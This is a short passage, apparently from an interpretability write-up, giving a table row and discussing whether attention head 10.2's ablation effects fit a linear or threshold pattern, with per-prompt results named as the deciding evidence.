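| Positive | Unchanged | Flat | Independent contributor |

The fifth and sixth steps matter most for a head like 10.2, because its effects before and after the ablation fit both the third row and the fourth. Its average response is nearly linear, which favours the third row, but only results for individual prompts could rule out a threshold that varies across prompts.
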